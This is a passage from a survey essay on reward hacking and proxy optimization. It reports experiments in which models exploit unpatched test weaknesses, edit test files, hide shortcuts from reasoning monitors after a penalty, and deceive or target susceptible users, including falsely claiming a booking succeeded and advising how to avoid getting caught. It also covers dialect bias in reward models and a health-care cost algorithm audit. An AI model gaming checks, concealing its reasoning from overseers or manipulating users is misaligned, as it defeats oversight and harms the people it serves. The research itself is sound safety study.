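The model may have reproduced the historical loopholes from its earlier training data, which could have included news reports, forums and policy documents that discussed them. In the drug patent system, the first patches from the experiment's training matched a 2003 law and then a 2013 court decision, and later ones matched reforms that legislators had proposed but not passed. Liu and colleagues see this as the model replaying the history of regulation through search, but a model that had partly memorized that history might also produce the best-known loopholes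 first.

Memory alone can't explain why training did better than the other methods on the historical systems, since all the methods started from the same model with the same memories. It might explain why training did better on those systems than on fiction, if training is good at drawing out what a model already knows. But Liu and colleagues also tested versions trained only on the historical systems, and the best of these beat direct training by more than 15 points on both planted sets, which would put it ahead of every method in the table. This suggests the model had learned something general about finding loopholes, though picking the best of several versions inflates the result.

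### Bigger penalties and longer lists

Each rule system already punished some outcomes. In the social media system, for example, the penalty for a suspended account was 100 points. Liu and colleagues multiplied these penalties by factors from zero to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the share of loopholes eventually found during training hardly changed.

This makes sense if a loophole is a plan that stays within the letter of the rules. Such a plan doesn't get the account suspended, so it incurs no penalty even when the penalty for suspension is twenty times larger. The experiment is therefore good evidence against raising existing penalties in the hope of covering new behavior, but weaker evidence about a penalty aimed at the loophole itself.

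General restraints on training did little better. On three high-stakes systems, training without any restraint found 70% of the loopholes. With the common safeguard of keeping the model close to its starting point, training found between 67% and 73%, depending on the safeguard's strength. Making the model's plans less varied lowered the figure to 57%, the largest reduction Liu and colleagues got from any of these measures.

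They also ran five of the historical systems for 100 rounds instead of ten. The model kept finding new loopholes throughout, 219 distinct ones in total, and the rules received 198 patches. Many patches banned the visible form of an exploit rather than the mechanism behind it, so the model often reused the mechanism in later plans and changed the wording to fit the patch.

But the patches did have an effect. The best scores came early, within the first two rounds for airline tickets and credit cards and by round 50 in every system. In four of the five systems, no plan passed in the last round. Someone who cares about the damage from loopholes, rather than their number, could count this as partial success. However, a pass rate of zero could also mean that the patches had become too restrictive for even honest plans to pass.

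All of this happened in a simulation, and one Gemini model both ran the simulated world and judged which loopholes matched. On a sample of 100 pairs, the judge agreed with the final human verdict 93 times. The two people who labeled the pairs agreed with each other 83 times, so people also differ on what counts as a match. Matching also favors broad plans. One plan for cheap air travel combined so many ticketing tricks that it matched nine of the ten airline amendments. In the real world, a traveler would have to make each trick work, and an airline might notice. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of economic damage, which seems right. Within the simulation, the historical systems meet all three of the Arbital conditions.

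### Blocking two weaknesses out of three

In SocioHack, the model could respond to a patch in countless ways. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, allowed only a few, which makes it easier to see how the model cheats after a patch. They trained a coding model with 14 billion parameters on programming problems and rewarded it for passing automatic tests with three known weaknesses, each of which let a program pass without solving the problem. They used a complete set of tests, which the model didn't train on, to check whether a program worked. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and below 10% on the complete ones.

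After about 180 training steps, 40% of the model's programs were hacks. Beigi and colleagues then made copies of the model and continued training each one differently. For three of the copies, they repaired two of the three known weaknesses and left one open, without telling the model. Sixty steps later, 85% to 91% of each copy's hacks used the remaining weakness. Those hacks alone made up 49% to 61% of all programs, depending on the copy, so each copy hacked more often than it had before the repairs. Without any repairs, the rate would have approached 65%, so repairing two of the weaknesses reduced hacking very little.

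This is strong evidence that cheating can move when someone blocks part of it, but weaker evidence that it moves to the nearest unblocked strategy, because only one known weakness was left. The model had also learned to cheat by then, so it may have shifted toward an exploit it already used occasionally instead of discovering a new one. When Beigi and colleagues questioned the copies about fixed examples, their ability to explain the remaining exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before their use of it did, which suggests that some learning occurred.

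Larger models also cheated more. In the same setup without repairs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up cheating on 8% of problems, a 7-billion model on 48%, and the 14-billion model on 65%. This fits the Arbital story, in which the trouble returned as the AI got smarter.

### An accurate reward and a quick relapse

Another copy trained on the complete tests. These remove the reward for every exploit at once, including any that nobody has noticed, so using them isn't a patch in the Arbital sense. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while the share of sound solutions recovered.

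After 80 steps of this, Beigi and colleagues brought the flawed tests back. Hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, whereas the original model had needed 164 to reach that level.

Beigi and colleagues attribute the quick return of cheating to knowledge that the accurate reward had left intact. They call this knowledge PRIME, and it consists of the abilities to judge whether a solution is right, predict whether the flawed tests would accept it, and explain how a wrong solution could pass. On a fixed set of hacks, the model showed all three abilities about 73% of the time, and this rate barely changed while its cheating almost disappeared. The rate fell back toward its starting level only in a copy of the model trained on random rewards.

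The remaining 3% may also have helped. Going from 3% to 25% takes fewer than four doublings of the odds, while an exploit that starts at one in a million needs about eighteen. Either way, a low rate of cheating after a period of accurate rewards isn't much protection if the developers return to the old score. If an agency has experts grade its chatbot's answers for a month and then goes back to star ratings, it should expect the old exploits to come back faster than they first appeared.

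The PRIME experiment meets the first Arbital condition but only partly meets the other two. The researchers planted the three weaknesses themselves and had complete tests to fall back on. Most developers don't have such tests, since they would already be using them if they did.

### Penalizing the admission

In October 2026, Google disclosed an accident that in effect tested a different kind of patch. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before answering. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the relevant passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and no production model came from it.

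Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% over the run, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning. Meanwhile, the features that Google associates with hacked solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise in suspicious features means 26% more hacks, then silent hacks became about four times as common ($1.26 \times 36.4 / 11.2 \approx 4.1$), while hacks the model mentioned openly fell by only about 10%. Anyone who judged the run by its vocabulary would have thought it had improved a lot while the model was cheating more.

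In a comparable run at Google, the scoring process could no longer see the model's reasoning, and the model kept mentioning hacking at a roughly constant rate. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning hacking in the penalized run. It may not have caused the extra hacking, since hacking often increases as training goes on.

The accident closely matches the Arbital argument. The penalty covered shortcuts that the model wrote about, and the most similar behavior it didn't cover was taking the same shortcuts without writing about them. Training optimized for reward, there are endless ways to avoid a topic in free text, and nobody has an exact definition of honest reasoning. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The amount of optimization pressure may also matter, since *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI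 paper, found that penalizing suspicious reasoning helped when the pressure was low.

Even a penalty unrelated to cheating can have this effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce an Anthropic experiment with openly available models. When training included the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the models still learned to hack, but their reasoning described them as solving the problem. One possible explanation is that the starting model would normally write about solving the problem, so continuing to write that way helps avoid the penalty.

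### Fixes that worked

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior in machine learning, including fixes that worked and one that didn't.

Agents fighting battles in the video game StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some units regrow their shields, so the agents let them recover and hit them again instead of killing them. After the researchers patched this exploit, the agents broke the simulator.

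Peter Whidden had an easier time blocking an exploit in an agent that played *Pokémon Red*. He rewarded the agent for seeing unfamiliar screens, to encourage it to explore. It stayed in the starting town, where moving water and flowers kept producing slightly new pictures. He raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. In an older robotics experiment, people watched through a single camera and judged whether a robot claw was holding an object. The robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. The researchers solved this problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

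In the Pokémon case, the exploit had one obvious cause, and the fix removed that cause rather than banning flowers. Dharna and colleagues suspect that a different fix, letting the agent see only which objects were present, might have led it to find novelty in some other way. Their collection can't be used to estimate how often fixes work, because they chose cases that were surprising, and successful fixes rarely are.

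### A penalty with a complete detector

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides controlled evidence that penalties can work. The model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 3, 5 and 9. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file holds the test that decides its reward. The model can edit both files, so it can cheat by changing the problem or the test. Because the task is simple arithmetic, the researchers can always check whether the model solved the original problem.

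Six of the first eight models trained this way never learned to cheat, although cheating would have earned full marks every time. They got better at arithmetic instead, so models aren't always likely to learn an exploit that is available to them.

Khalifa and colleagues took the models that hadn't learned to cheat and first trained them on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, which had cheated in 1.2% of them without being told to. Several models then began to exploit the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One with 7 billion weights ended up cheating more than 96% of the time, though a Llama model of similar size still hardly cheated.

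The researchers tried several remedies on the model that cheated most. One was a penalty for cheating. An honest solution earned 1, a failed attempt earned 0 and a successful cheat earned $1-p$, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and the larger ones worked better. The model's true performance recovered and kept improving.

The scoring explains why this can happen. If $q$ is the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, honesty pays better than certain cheating whenever

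$$q > 1-p.$$

Under the largest penalty, the model has to solve only a quarter of the problems for honesty to earn more reward than cheating, compared with three quarters under the smallest. A cheat earns more than a failure under all three penalties, so the model still has some reason to cheat on problems it can't solve.

A strict instruction not to touch the tests also suppressed cheating, but the model's true performance fell to zero. With a milder version, true performance was near 40%. Removing the dishonest examples before reinforcement learning began worked best. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the problems.

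The penalty didn't push the model toward a neighboring exploit because it covered every exploit. Every way to cheat in this environment requires changing a file, and simply comparing the files before and after reveals any change. The researchers also have an exact definition of success. Countdown-Code therefore meets the first Arbital condition but not the other two, much like the tic-tac-toe example. SocioHack had no comparable detector, and when Liu and colleagues asked the trained model to review its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes.

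The benefits agency falls somewhere between the two. It can check every confirmation number against its records, so it could penalize every false one. Wrong reassurance about a partner who has moved in is harder to detect, because someone has to work out the right answer for each household.

Khalifa and colleagues also tested their models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, where the models cheated by writing the answers to the visible tests into their programs. The model that had cheated most did this in 38% of its passing solutions. Larger penalties during the arithmetic training reduced that figure to as little as 15%, and from 14% to 3% on a harder set of problems. So a penalty for one exploit reduced a related exploit that it didn't cover, the opposite of what happened in the PRIME experiment. The repairs there left one kind of cheating fully rewarded, whereas this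 penalty made honest work the better choice throughout training. Even with the penalty, the model still cheated more on HumanEval than it had before any of this training, when it cheated in only 3% of its passing solutions.

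## Experiments on who is harmed when models are optimized

The experiments with blocked exploits measured how often a model cheats, but they involved no users who could be harmed. Training that depends on people's ratings or writing can affect some groups more than others. The model might learn to identify people who are already easy to exploit, copy a disadvantage from its data, or put one group at a disadvantage even though the groups started out equal.

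### A chatbot trained on simulated ratings

The hypothetical benefits chatbot could earn more stars by giving false reassurance only to users who couldn't check it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether real models learn to do this. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, openly available chatbot that had already been through safety training. In one task, it acted as a therapist for people struggling with habits such as gambling, drinking or theft. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the users' backgrounds and opening messages, and a copy of Llama that wasn't trained in the experiment rated the replies in the users' place.

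The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model on these labels, had the updated model hold new conversations, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

When every simulated user rewarded the model for encouraging a bad habit, it began to do so within a few rounds, despite its safety training. In one conversation, a pharmacist considers selling her pharmacy's medication to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model calls the plan clever and advises her how to avoid getting caught.

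Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for that, so the researchers also trained models on a mixed population. Some profiles suggested the user was gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and only those users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The others seemed independent. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

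As in the benefits example, the model could tell the two kinds of user apart, so it could raise the ratings of the 2% without lowering anyone else's. The selection step may also have helped, because only 6.25% of conversations counted as thumbs up. If the researchers ranked all the conversations together, a group making up 2% of them could supply as much as 32% of the positive examples.

Harmful behavior also rose in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to one small model. But all the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the setup are unrealistic. They argue that targeting can emerge even if only a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback.

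### Fixes that failed

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the model's harmful behavior fell only a little, although its scores on public safety tests improved.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round. They tried a general question about harm, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often reduced harm, but none worked best in every setting. In the therapy task, the filter caught much of the harmful encouragement, but the model being trained could still learn it from the borderline cases that passed.

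The filters did worst on a task where the chatbot tries to book something, such as a flight, and gets an error message the user can't see. Without a filter, the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. With one, it stopped lying but talked users out of booking instead. That looks like a nearest unblocked strategy, since both behaviors avoid the low ratings that follow an honest report of the error. But the unfiltered model also sometimes discouraged users, for example by bringing up the weather in New York, so the filter may have strengthened an existing habit. A vague prompt doesn't explain the failure, because the filter's instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

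Ordinary tests also missed the targeting of susceptible users. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on public tests for flattery and toxicity. A test without susceptible users can't reveal behavior that appears only with them. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

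### Susceptible and disadvantaged users

A susceptible user in this experiment is someone who rewards harmful advice, and need not be poor or powerless. One published example is a married IT manager who tends to follow the advice of people he sees as authorities. He is probably better off than one of the independent users, a single nurse who has spent the money for her advanced courses on lottery tickets.

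In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the profiles differed only in favorite color. The susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to give harmful advice to users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles described susceptible users as gullible. Society has never disadvantaged people for liking red, so in that sense training created a disadvantage. But it didn't create the susceptibility, because the researchers had decided in advance which users would reward bad advice.

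Hiding the profiles may not prevent this. In another version, both kinds of user sent identical opening messages, and the model had to infer from the rest of the conversation who was susceptible. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. Because the model sometimes misidentified users, it also harmed some who would never have rewarded it for doing so.

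Among real users, socially disadvantaged people might still be more susceptible. Disadvantages tend to cluster, so someone with little money may also have no adviser to check a chatbot's answer. But people whom institutions have treated badly may be more suspicious of official advice. The experiment can't settle this because it had no real users. The flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 can't settle it either, because the whole public received it.

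*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) offers a better way to measure targeting. It considers companies that secretly instruct a chat assistant to steer customers toward an option it wouldn't otherwise recommend. The test uses two matched messages, one in which the customer mentions a vulnerability and one in which the customer says the opposite. If the secret goal increases exploitation more after the first message than after the second, the assistant is using the disclosure against the customer. The pressure here comes from the company's instruction rather than from training on ratings, but the benefits agency could use the same method. A tester could ask the same question as someone with an adviser and as someone without one, before and after a round of training.

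### Reward models and African American English

A proxy can also disadvantage a group before anyone trains a chatbot on it. African American English has its own consistent grammar, but many Americans have long treated it as bad English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on this dialect. They took 1,843 test items in which one of two answers was supposed to be better and used software to rewrite everything in African American English. After the rewrite, every reward model picked the better answer less often, by 4 percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

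Some of the mistakes concerned safety. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but it preferred an answer that supplied a number when the question was worded "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 models also scored the rewritten answers lower than the originals. Clumsy rewriting could partly explain this, because when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, nine models scored African American English higher, six scored standard English higher, and two showed no clear difference. Those texts were mostly tweets with no question attached, which reward models don't normally score, so neither test is decisive. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of a disadvantage, though it also depends on the rewritten texts.

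Newer reward models also show no consistent penalty. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten of them reasoning problems in both dialects, each with the same correct answer. On average, they favored standard English for problems about algorithms and African American English for logic and planning, but all the differences were small. One reward model reversed its average preference when its developers built it on an instruction-tuned version of the same base model.

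The disadvantage also appears outside reward models. Chatbots from every family Yang tested, including GPT-5.5, reasoned worse on problems written in African American English. Across nine smaller models, accuracy fell by about 3.1 percentage points, compared with at most 1.2 when Yang translated the problems or added random typing noise. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the dialect makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training sets, and filters disproportionately remove it.

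Yang didn't train any models, so the study can't show which stage of training causes the gap. Mire and colleagues didn't train chatbots on their reward models. A chatbot trained on a less accurate score would probably serve these speakers worse, but neither study shows how much worse.

### Overt and covert prejudice

Linguists often measure prejudice about speech by playing listeners recordings in two dialects and asking them to judge the speakers. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method to text. The researchers paired tweets in African American English, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up", with standard versions, such as "I am so happy". They put each text into an unfinished sentence about what a person who says this tends to be, then compared the probabilities that language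 models gave to completions such as "lazy" and "intelligent". The prompts never mentioned race. A version with unpaired tweets had similar results overall.

Researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models linked African American English to words that were more negative than the stereotypes about African Americans that people had reported in any study since 1933. In hypothetical trials for first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who spoke African American English and 22.8% of those who spoke standard English.

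When the researchers asked about African Americans openly, the answers were much more positive. To see whether feedback training had caused this, they compared GPT-3, which didn't have it, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favorability of the overt stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The favorability of the covert stereotypes changed from −1.15 to −1.03, which could easily be chance. The gap between overt and covert therefore grew from about 1.4 points to 2.1 because the overt stereotypes improved. OpenAI changed more than the feedback training between the two models, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment.

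Those models are now old, but newer models still show covert dialect bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models. Eighteen rated writers of African American English as more toxic than writers of standard English, and 16 rated them as less intelligent. Of 304 combinations of model and task, 121 showed a statistically significant difference. The most extreme model, Llama 4 Maverick, put the probability of imprisonment at 22% for writers of African American English and zero for writers of standard English. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when a model compares two matched tweets than when it rates them separately, which is a concern for software that ranks job applicants.

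The size of the effect varies a lot. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, asked ten models to judge tenants, neighbors and roommates. African American English made negative adjectives about 17% more likely on average. That was only modestly more than the variation from trivial differences between sentences, such as whether a person liked red or blue. Both "dirty" and "clean" also became more likely for roommates who used the dialect, so part of the effect may come from the models' difficulty with unfamiliar text.

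### A displaced prejudice or an incomplete patch?

Feedback training reduced overt prejudice but left covert prejudice in place. This looks a little like Google's accident, in which a model kept taking shortcuts after its outputs no longer mentioned them. But Google's model still earned reward for its shortcuts, whereas Hofmann and colleagues report no comparable reward for covert prejudice. Covert prejudice also showed no significant change as overt prejudice shrank, though it should have grown if the prejudice had moved to the nearest unblocked strategy. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets lack examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The training is therefore better described as an incomplete fix.

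*Aligned but Blind* (2025) compares versions of Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training. Openly biased answers fell from about 50% to 8%, but implicit bias in word-association tests increased. The paper's explanation is that the aligned model read "black" and "white" as colors, so its restraint about race didn't apply. When the prompts used racially associated names instead, the bias disappeared, and the aligned model made the biased association 38.5% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance.

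So a patch can make things worse even when the model isn't being optimized to get around it. The remedy depends on the cause. If the patch is only incomplete, developers can add matched pairs of dialect texts to the feedback data, and they have no special reason to expect the prejudice to reappear elsewhere. If covert prejudice earned reward, for example because raters preferred answers that relied on it, they would also have to change the reward.

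### How average error drives users away

A group can also lose out when the score is accurate and nobody is prejudiced. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes a company that repeatedly retrains a system on data from its current users. The system minimizes average error, so larger groups have more influence. Users who get worse results are more likely to leave, so the next version has less data from their group and gives it less weight. The group's results then get worse, and more of its members leave.

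For a group $k$, the expected number of users in the next round is

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the group's average error, $\nu(R_k)$ is the share of its users who stay, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. If the error rate stays constant, the group settles at $b_k/(1-\nu(R_k))$ users.

Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 users per round and have error rates of 10% and 20%, and the share of each group that leaves every round equals its error rate. The groups settle at 10,000 and 5,000 users. The average error is then 13.3%, compared with 15% if the groups were the same size, so the average improves because badly served people have left. Retraining on the remaining users would give the second group only a third of the weight.

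A system that starts out treating two groups equally can end up serving one of them. In an example from the paper, the system must guess a single number for everyone, but the right answer is −1 for one group and 1 for the other. The error is the squared distance from the guess. With equal numbers of users, the best guess is 0, which is equally bad for both groups. If the share of a group that stays is $e^{-R}$, where $R$ is the group's error, about 37% of each group remains. If one group then gains a few extra users by chance, the best guess moves toward that group, so more of its members stay and more of the others leave. By this formula, a small difference in size grows by a factor of $3/e \approx 1.10$ each round. If the guess had stayed at 0, the difference would have shrunk to 37% of its size each round.

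Hashimoto and colleagues also tested people's reactions to real autocomplete software. They trained ten systems on different mixtures of tweets in African American and standard English. About 1,000 online workers used the systems to retype tweets, then said whether they would keep using them. The researchers simulated the later rounds from these answers because running the whole loop would have cost too much. The workers didn't necessarily speak the dialect they typed, so the study doesn't show that speakers of that dialect would leave at these rates.

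To fix this, they ignored errors below a certain size during training and gave large errors extra weight. This limits the average error of any group above a chosen minimum size, even if nobody knows who belongs to it. Retention for African American English rose from 70% to 85%, with only a slight fall for standard English. By the formula above, that increase would double the number of users in the long run.

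Hashimoto and colleagues warn that the method may protect people other than the historically disadvantaged, and they don't recommend it for loans or college admissions. An attacker who generates large errors can also look like a badly served minority. The feedback loop also depends on people being able to leave. A welfare claimant can't switch agencies, but she can give up on the agency's chatbot, and then her questions will be missing from the next round of training data.

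### Which argument each mechanism supports

These experiments involve three mechanisms, and a developer who confuses them could choose a remedy that makes the harm worse.

| | Targeting susceptible users | Disadvantage in the proxy | Neglect through averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | Harmful behavior toward these users raises the score | The score is less accurate for the group | The group's errors hardly affect the score |
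| Likely effect of more training on the same score | More harm | Possibly more harm | Little improvement, or a growing gap if users leave |
| Likely effect of giving the group more weight | More harm | Little improvement until someone corrects the score | Less harm |

Giving a neglected group more weight, a natural fairness remedy, would backfire if its members rated bad advice highly. Training would then push the therapy chatbot even more strongly toward encouraging their habits.

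Targeting supports the argument from optimization pressure because the original model rarely behaved this way, and training on ratings made the behavior common toward the people who rewarded it. Targeting supports the argument from structural disadvantage only if those people are also disadvantaged in society, which Williams and colleagues didn't test.

A reward model that disadvantages speakers of a dialect mainly supports the structural argument. These speakers can get worse service because people hold their dialect in contempt and because it is missing from training data, even if optimization never searches for an exploit. If the contempt is itself an injustice, penalizing someone for her dialect may also compound it. Optimization pressure could magnify the problem, but testing this would require training chatbots on these reward models and measuring how well they serve speakers of the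 dialect.

Neglect through averaging supports the structural argument when the small group is also marginalized. It fits especially well with the concern about uncounted failures, because people who leave stop generating data. Optimization also contributes, since the system minimizes a score, but the system isn't searching for a way to drive anyone out. As with the left-handed users, neglect alone doesn't show that the group deserves extra priority.

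The remedies can also conflict. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends learning what each person wants, which would help people whose needs disappear in an average. But it warns that a model with this knowledge could exploit a user's emotional vulnerabilities. If the benefits agency recorded which users have no adviser, it could refer them to a person for help. If it also gave that record to a chatbot trained on star ratings, the chatbot could use it to single out users it could mislead with little risk of being caught.

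## Audits and incidents in deployed systems

The training experiments showed that a proxy can be less accurate for one group than for another. A similar problem had already affected patients in American hospitals, where software that chose who should get extra help used health care spending to measure illness.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run care management programs, which give people with complicated illnesses more attention from nurses and extra doctor's appointments. These programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to predict who needs them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, tools like it score roughly 200 million Americans a year.

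Outside researchers can rarely examine how commercial software works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's scores, its inputs and the quantity it predicted, along with a large hospital's records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software used one year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and bills but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the program and referred anyone else above the 55th percentile to their doctor, who considered whether to enroll them.

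Cost was a reasonable thing to predict because sick people usually need more care, insurers record every bill, and the program's goals included saving money. The predictions also matched actual costs about equally well for both races. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The software was calibrated for cost by the standard from the clinic example.

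The score was badly calibrated for illness. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients with the same score. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

The two results fit together because less money went to Black patients' care, so software that predicted cost accurately was bound to underestimate how sick they were. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the data had insurance, but an insured patient may still lack transport, time off work or someone to watch the children. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to distrust of the health system and to the way doctors treat Black patients. In one randomized trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

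Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses than White patients on average (1.9 against 1.2), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). An audit that compared only selection rates and costs could have concluded that the software favored Black patients, who accounted for 11.9% of the records but 17.7% of automatic selections.

### Who would get the help

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data to see how much the choice of prediction target mattered. The models used the same inputs, again without race, and differed only in what they predicted. One predicted "avoidable" costs, which are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

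| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness rather than spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group then accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending. Whether the loss in spending captured matters depends on the program's purpose, and the evidence Obermeyer and colleagues cite suggests that such programs don't reduce total costs.

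The audit's best-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it, until the next White patient and the next Black patient in line were equally sick. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which real software would have to predict. The 46.5% therefore measures the size of the gap, and the table gives a better idea of what a new target would achieve.

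Doctors corrected very little of the gap. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same number from each score bracket but picked those with the most predicted illness, that share would have been 26.9%.

### Two explanations for one failure

Structural disadvantage made cost a worse proxy for health needs among Black patients. Unequal access to care had already lowered spending on them, and the software then offered them less help because of that low spending, which is a case of compounding injustice. The failure was hard to notice because such software was usually judged by how well it predicted cost.

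Medical bills differ from the neighborhood crime records that Loi and colleagues discuss. Those records would lose much of their value in a just society, whereas bills would become a better guide to illness because equally sick people would get equal care. Bills would pass the counterfactual test, yet they misled the hospital because the society wasn't just. An auditor therefore needs to check both whether evidence depends on an injustice and whether an injustice distorts it.

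Good engineering didn't solve the problem because training rewarded the software for using anything that predicted cost, including signs that a patient had trouble getting care. A more accurate cost model would have reproduced the spending gap more closely. This failure is related to Goodhart's law, since the software served its purpose badly even though it predicted cost, its proxy, well.

But this flaw could do harm without anything searching for it. It affected scores across most of the range, and anyone with the records could have found it by comparing how ill patients with the same score were. A clerk who ranked patients by last year's bills would probably have disadvantaged Black patients in much the same way. Even someone who thinks adversarial failures are far-fetched has to take this one seriously, because it doesn't depend on the claim that a strong search makes rare flaws likely.

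### After the audit

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. A new target that combined illness with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on existing data, so the 84% does not measure an improvement in care. The 2019 paper describes a rollout only as a goal for a later version.

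Later researchers have used the case to study other parts of the design. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines the choice of inputs. Adding data can make a model worse when its target is biased, though developers often assume that more data can only help. Suppose people who live far from a hospital are slightly sicker than others but see doctors less. Adding distance to the model would improve its cost predictions but worsen its ranking of patients by illness. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for comparing possible targets before training a full model. The paper reports that the method could identify the least biased target in the health costs example from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

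In 2020 Congress asked a federal agency to review health care algorithms that use race or ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. One such algorithm, a formula for kidney function, included an adjustment that made Black patients look healthier than otherwise similar White patients, which could delay a transplant. Both this formula and the cost software could underestimate Black patients' needs, although only the formula included race.

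### Intersecting groups

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the model for auditing intersecting groups. It tested three companies' gender classifiers on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, each labeled by gender and skin type. IBM's classifier was wrong for 12.1% of all faces, 20.3% of women, 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. As in the General Motors case, comparing only women with men would have shown a problem but badly understated it for darker-skinned women.

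Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) applied a similar approach to language models in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real, and asked what care each patient should get. Every case appeared in 32 versions with identical medical details. One version gave no social information, and the others described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless or wealthy. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and often recommended only basic tests or none for patients with low or middle incomes. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as was medically justified.

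Only the label changed, so it must have caused the difference. Hospital records usually don't allow such a clear inference. The models made errors in both directions. A missing scan and an unnecessary psychiatric assessment are both failures, but they could cancel out in an audit that only counted how much care each group received. However, no patient's treatment depended on these answers, so the study measures how the models respond to written cases, not how much harm they have done.

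### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

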